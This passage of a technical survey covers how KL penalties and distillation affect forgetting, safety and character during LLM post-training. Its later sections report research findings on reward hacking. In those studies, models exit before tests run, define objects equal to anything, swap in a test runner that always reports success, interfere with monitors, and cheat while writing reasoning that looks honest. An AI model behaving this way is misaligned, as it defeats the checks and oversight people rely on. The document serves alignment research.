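Developers have started to use this method on large models trained without a penalty. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that training for one objective after another can gradually damage earlier abilities, so the developers added distillation as the final stage. The teachers are the final checkpoints of earlier SFT and RL stages, and the prompts come from those teachers' training sets. Each prompt needs only one response, because the score is based on comparing the student with a teacher instead of comparing responses with each other. The developers say this stage quickly recovers earlier abilities, but their description of it gives no scores from before and after.

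Some of GLM-5's human style comes more directly from responses written by human experts. The developers included these in the general RL stage because they found that training only on model-written text tends to make responses verbose and formulaic. They call the expert responses "stylistic and qualitative anchors". If distillation preserves this style, it does so because one of the teachers had already learned it.

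*Nemotron-Cascade 2* puts distillation in the middle of its pipeline. It reports that training on instruction following can make responses less appealing to people, and that training on human preferences can weaken instruction following. Some training with verifiable rewards also reduces entropy and shortens reasoning, which can hurt math. For each category of test, the teacher is the checkpoint with the best validation score.

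A model can also gain and lose abilities within a single run. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) describes saving a checkpoint every 10 RL steps and keeping each one as a possible teacher. The student starts as the checkpoint with the best overall validation score and learns from others that solve problems it misses.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage". In the recipes described here, that stage always comes after pretraining. Distillation from an SFT or RL checkpoint can restore what that checkpoint still had, but not pretrained habits it had already lost. Distillation also works best if the student still sometimes writes what the teacher would. Otherwise, according to Thinking Machines, it needs much larger batches.

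Distillation can cause forgetting too. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student learned from different teachers in five successive stages. During the coding stage, its score on one earlier benchmark fell from 43.24 to 30.55. With replay, which keeps the student close to its previous version on material from earlier stages, the average score after all five stages was 3.80 points higher than without it. The gains were about 3 points each in logic, math and code, and 9.36 points in safety, which comes closest to measuring a disposition. Instruction following, the newest skill, was essentially unchanged. The reference again moved after every stage, but replay applied it to the prompts on which earlier behavior was at risk.

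## What models kept and lost

The replay experiment measured safety as well as logic, math and code. Most studies of forgetting measure only abilities, because tests of ability are easy to find and score. There is less evidence about safety behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, and even less about values. Some of the most informative experiments also used no KL penalty, so they show how much a model can keep without the penalty, but not what the penalty preserves.

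### Little forgetting without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget under RL and SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL term. They then tested the language models on six standard benchmarks unrelated to the new task, including ones for general knowledge, coding, instruction following and common falsehoods.

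RL improved performance on the new task and hardly changed scores on the other tests. Models trained with SFT reached similar performance on the new task but lost earlier abilities. The difference was largest in math, where even small gains from SFT came with a large drop on the other tests.

The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. To test this with many complete training runs, they built a small version of the problem. They taught a small network to classify images of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only on telling even digits from odd ones and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so the network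 could solve the new task in many different ways.

In this miniature task, which used a small image classifier, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and the RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. For the language models, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 71%, a lower figure that Shenfeld and colleagues attributed to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

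These figures are for the forward KL, but the direction used in KL penalties predicted forgetting nearly as well in the miniature task, with an R² of 0.93. If low divergence on the new task causes the lower forgetting, a penalty applied only to training prompts should help preserve abilities that those prompts don't use. InstructGPT is a partial counterexample, since even a penalty a hundred times the usual strength did not fully restore its reading comprehension.

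### Why RL tends to stay close

RL differs from SFT in two ways that might explain the result. The model learns from its own responses, and training makes its incorrect responses less likely. To test which difference matters, the researchers trained models on the chemistry questions with two more methods. A version of RL that learned only from correct responses preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which learned from correct and incorrect responses written by other sources, behaved like SFT. The advantage of RL therefore seems to come from training on the model's own responses.

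In the digit task, for example, suppose the starting network gives an image of an even digit a 60% probability of being "4", 15% of being "6" and 5% of being "8", with the remaining 20% on odd digits. RL rewards every even answer, so the network can stop giving odd answers and keep the even ones in their original proportions. It then answers "4" 75% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting network is log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. An SFT dataset might instead label every such image "8". A network that learns to always answer "8" is equally correct, but its divergence is log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats.

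SFT can also stay close to the original model if its training data does. With labels chosen to minimize the divergence, SFT made the small network forget less than RL had.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for pass/fail rewards, RL without a penalty converges to the always-successful policy nearest its starting point. In the ideal case, this is the starting policy restricted to its successful responses. As the penalty weight β falls toward zero, the optimum of the penalized objective approaches the same policy. On this account, a run that begins at the reference is therefore anchored to it even when β is zero.

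The proof requires the possible policies to form a convex set, but a neural network's policies generally don't. Noise can also overcome the tendency. For example, in nearly all of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs, the model came to write only one of two equally rewarded numbers, even with a KL penalty.

The nearest successful policy is also not necessarily a good one, because staying close to the reference favors whichever way of succeeding was already most common. In the earlier programming example, the reference was a hundred times as likely to trick the tests as to solve the task honestly. The nearest policy that always passes would therefore trick the tests 99% of the time.

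### From short tasks to long runs

It is unclear how far these results apply to the training of large reasoning models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained fairly small models on one narrow task at a time, and they acknowledge that behavior at the largest scales is unknown. They also did not study RL on responses from older versions of the policy, a method that large systems like Mistral's use to save time. Developers do report forgetting in longer training, such as NVIDIA's extended first run and GLM-5's successive RL stages.

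The multimodal study *APO* found forgetting in a model of the same size as Shenfeld and colleagues'. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which accepts images as well as text, on 20,000 questions, most of them about math, science or charts. Scores on two tests of visual math were:

| | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 60.5 | 37.5 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 |
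| GRPO with adjusted KL penalty | 66.1 | 40.1 |

Removing the ordinary penalty added 3.6 points on MathVista. Most of that came from questions about statistics, where the score was 78.1 without the penalty and 69.4 with it. But the model trained with the penalty did better on general tests of image understanding, and its scores varied less during training. *APO* presents this comparison only as a chart, so the size of the loss is hard to judge. (One sentence in the paper also attributes the late decline on MathVista to the wrong model. Its later analysis makes clear that the model without the penalty declined.)

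The adjusted penalty is weaker for correct answers to hard questions. If $d$ is the share of sampled responses that are wrong, each correct response has its β multiplied by

$$f(d) = 1 - e^{\,e(d-1)}$$

When four of eight responses are correct, each correct one receives 74% of the full KL penalty. When only one is correct, it receives 29%. Wrong responses always receive the full penalty. The final model, which was also trained with a penalty for long wrong answers, improved from 54.1 to 61.3 on MMStar and from 47.6 to 48.9 on MMMU, the two general tests in the published table. These results suggest that the tradeoff between learning and forgetting depends on where the penalty applies as well as how strong it is.

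A short run without a penalty can preserve abilities well, but its result doesn't reliably predict what a longer or different run will preserve. None of these measurements covers how a model uses its abilities.

### Refusals after training on math

Models learn to refuse harmful requests partly through post-training. In tests reported in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 26% of a set of harmful prompts, and the instruction-tuned version to 14%. The choice of reference policy therefore matters here too.

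Cho and colleagues analyze how RLVR should affect safety. They treat a response as following one of many possible paths. Path $r$ succeeds at the task with probability $g(r)$ and is safe with probability $s(r)$. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each path by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales, so the change in the safety rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}$$

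If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and the safety rate doesn't change. If successful responses tend to be less safe, the safety rate falls. The change is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two policies.

That bound is often too loose to be useful. Suppose the reference solves a problem 80% of the time, and training at a very small β produces a model that always succeeds by keeping only the reference's successful paths. The chi-squared divergence is then 1/0.8 − 1, or 0.25, so the bound allows the safety rate to change by up to 50 percentage points. If the reference succeeded less than half the time, the bound would exceed 100 points, which is more than any rate can change.

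The analysis also leaves out the main practical concern, which is whether math training weakens refusals. Math training doesn't include harmful requests, so neither the reward nor the penalty applies to them directly. The optimal policy would leave its answers to those requests unchanged, but a real network uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt. The effect on refusals therefore depends on how the network generalizes, which only experiments can show.

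Cho and colleagues tested models before and after RLVR on five sets of harmful prompts, using two automatic judges. Across all models and prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR. After SFT on reasoning examples, it rose by 24.8 points. They conclude that RLVR maintains safety, but the average conceals differences between models. On the largest set, 1,000 prompts from a collection called BeaverTails, the rates of harmful answers were:

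| Starting model | Before | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained only | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 52.6% (GRPO), 38.0% (REINFORCE++) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 17.1% (math), 14.9% (code) |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% |

The large improvements were in the math model, which initially answered most harmful prompts. The 32-billion-parameter model was the safest at the start, but on one prompt set its rate of harmful answers rose by more than half. The standard errors are about one percentage point on each figure, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. On the other four sets, its rate changed by 2.5 points or less in either direction. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did far more damage. Two models fine-tuned from the same starting point had harmful-answer rates of 27.5% and 50.3% on BeaverTails.

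Cho and colleagues' study doesn't show that the penalty protected safety. They trained their own models with β at 0.0001 or 0.001, both very weak anchors, and didn't vary it to test its effect. RL's own tendency to stay close to its starting point could explain the results just as well. The study also cites earlier reports that RL can erode safety, so the outcome probably depends on the model and the training.

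### A KL term against emergent misalignment

A stronger test of values is to train a model on bad behavior in one area and see how much its behavior worsens in others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave harmful advice or expressed bigoted views on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

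Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL term could prevent it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, with and without a penalty toward the original model. An automatic judge then scored the model's answers to general questions and to new questions from the same field as the training data. These are the percentages of answers that it judged misaligned:

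| Training data | General, no penalty | General, with penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty reduced misalignment on general questions by at least 90% for every dataset, but it reduced what the model learned from the data by only 31% to 62%. The model kept most of its general character while still learning much of the narrow behavior, so the penalty did more than slow down training uniformly. Each figure comes from a single run, though the researchers found a similar pattern with a 32-billion-parameter model.

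To measure how much the penalty hinders learning on harmless tasks, Kaczér and colleagues wrote algebra problems in which the symbols for operations had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The model learned to solve 30% to 38% of them without the penalty, but 1% or fewer with it. The reference policy gives the newly correct answers very low probability, and the penalty applies whether a new convention is harmless or harmful. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language the model had barely learned. Accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

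Adding other data worked better overall. The researchers mixed in 5% of ordinary chat examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the original model did. This kept misalignment on general questions at or below 1.5% and barely affected what the model learned from the narrow dataset or the swapped algebra. The extra data may have helped, like the pretraining text in InstructGPT's training, by covering prompts that the main training did not.

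This experiment gives some support to the idea that a KL term can preserve character, but its penalty compared the two models' next-token probabilities along the dataset's fixed answers, whereas the penalty in RL uses the policy's own samples. The researchers also ran a small GRPO experiment, in which a β of 0.1 lowered accuracy on grade-school math from 90.7% to 87.7%, but they measured no misalignment there.

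The protection from a KL penalty may not last into later stages of training either. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a small amount of further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread.

Emergent misalignment is hard to measure reliably. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples initially seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but that differences in response length explained most of this effect. When lengths were made equal, models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning, even in the pretrained model, could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The pretrained prior may therefore influence where bad behavior emerges,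 as well as what good behavior survives.

### Reward hacking with and without the penalty

Late in 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during RL became misaligned in other settings. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), reproduced the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. Unlike the studies above, theirs varied an RL penalty and then measured the model's character.

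Researchers gave four models programming problems with a flawed test system. A program could pass without solving the problem, for example by exiting before the tests ran or by defining an object that evaluated as equal to anything. The prompt described these tricks and included an instruction not to use them. Passing the tests earned a reward of 4, and using the right format earned 1. The researchers trained the models with β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and the models learned to cheat in most of these settings.

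At β = 0.02, the KL penalty could do little to stop a model from learning a trick that raised its reward. Even if the reference policy used the trick once in a million responses and the trained model used it every time, the penalty would subtract only 0.28 units of reward.

Golechha and colleagues report more misalignment without the penalty, but their published scores only partly support this. Their main measure of misalignment averages several tests, including whether a model interferes with a system that monitors it and whether it frames a colleague. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% at β = 0.02. In a wider set of runs with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the score with one style of hint was 8.6% at β = 0 and 4.4% at β = 0.1. Lower β also made models learn to cheat sooner and more consistently, so the penalty may have reduced misalignment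 by reducing the cheating.

The experiments used few random seeds. The comparison runs, which had the tricks disabled, used β = 0.02, so they don't show how much misalignment would have appeared at β = 0 without cheating. In another setting, the models first learned about the tricks from synthetic documents, and all runs used β = 0. There, the 7-billion-parameter model drifted slightly toward misalignment even with the tricks disabled.

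The difference was clearer in the models' written reasoning. Without the penalty, the Olmo models tended to reason openly about cheating before they did it. With the penalty, they more often reasoned as though solving the problem honestly, then cheated. Golechha and colleagues first saw this in a few runs and did not claim that the penalty caused it. The same pattern appeared in a preliminary follow-up with more seeds and a Qwen model.

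One possible explanation is that the penalty is summed over tokens. Suppose that cheating adds 13.8 nats whether or not the model discusses it, and that 200 tokens of reasoning about how to cheat would add another 0.1 nats each. Open cheating then adds 33.8 nats, while silent cheating adds only 13.8 and earns the same reward. Ye and colleagues make a similar argument, that such a penalty favors changing the answer and leaving the reasoning alone. If this argument applies here, the penalty kept the model's written reasoning humanlike but weakened its connection to what the model did.

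Golechha and colleagues suggest that such silent cheating may involve more memorization, and that this could be why it led to less misalignment. They also warn that tests may miss misalignment in models that don't reason openly about their goals. A lower misalignment score with the penalty could therefore mean that the model kept more of its character, or only that it revealed less of its misalignment.

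### No penalty and little broad misconduct

In June 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov published *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, for which they trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b without a KL penalty on a wide range of exploitable coding tasks. The models discovered the exploits during training without being told about them. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before exploiting a task. On tasks designed so that no single trick would work everywhere, it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success.

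Both models also cheated more on new tasks, especially those that resembled the training tasks. But Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no change in the models' general character. Scores on six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study were near zero before and after training, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes interfered with a monitor at both points. A broader automated comparison of GPT-OSS-120b before and after RL also showed no significant difference. Nor did the models become misaligned when they learned to cheat despite instructions that called cheating evil.

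Both models became misaligned after SFT on bad examples, but their character survived a good deal of training in dishonest behavior without an explicit anchor. This fits the idea that RL tends to find nearby solutions, although Yudelson and Ivanov ran no comparison with a KL penalty. They also say their training may have been too weak to change the models more deeply. Near the end of the GPT-OSS-120b run, a small fraction of responses contained random tokens, so the training had begun to damage the model's output.

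### Sentences and plans

These results give some support for expecting humanlike dispositions to persist when the final policy diverges little from the reference. RL can only reinforce behavior that the model samples, and a model trained on human text mostly samples things that people might do. A strategy that no person would think of is unlikely to appear in the samples, so training will rarely reward it. If the final policy stays close to the starting model, most of its untested behavior should resemble what the starting model would have done.

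One objection to KL penalties is that they mostly constrain how a model writes and leave its plans largely free. A penalty can prevent gibberish and still allow a model to cheat in fluent prose. The divergence depends on how improbable the tokens are under the reference policy, not on their consequences, and a command that deletes a temporary file may differ by only a few tokens from one that deletes a company's records.

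The coding experiments support the objection in cases where misconduct earns reward. Models cheated with or without the penalty, which seems to have affected their explanations more than their actions. But Kaczér and colleagues' penalty preserved much more than grammar, since it kept the model from giving harmful advice on subjects absent from the training data. Plans consist of tokens too, so the penalty can act on them, though it is weakest against a bad plan that takes only one or two unusual decisions and is otherwise ordinary.

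None of these studies trained a model on tasks that didn't reward cheating, using several strengths of the KL penalty during RL, and then measured values such as candor, kindness or respect for other people's wishes. Cho and colleagues measured safety at a fixed, tiny β for each model size. Golechha and colleagues varied β, but on tasks that rewarded cheating. A proper test would also need to compare models that had learned their tasks equally well, because a strong penalty slows learning, and a model that has learned less will usually have changed less.
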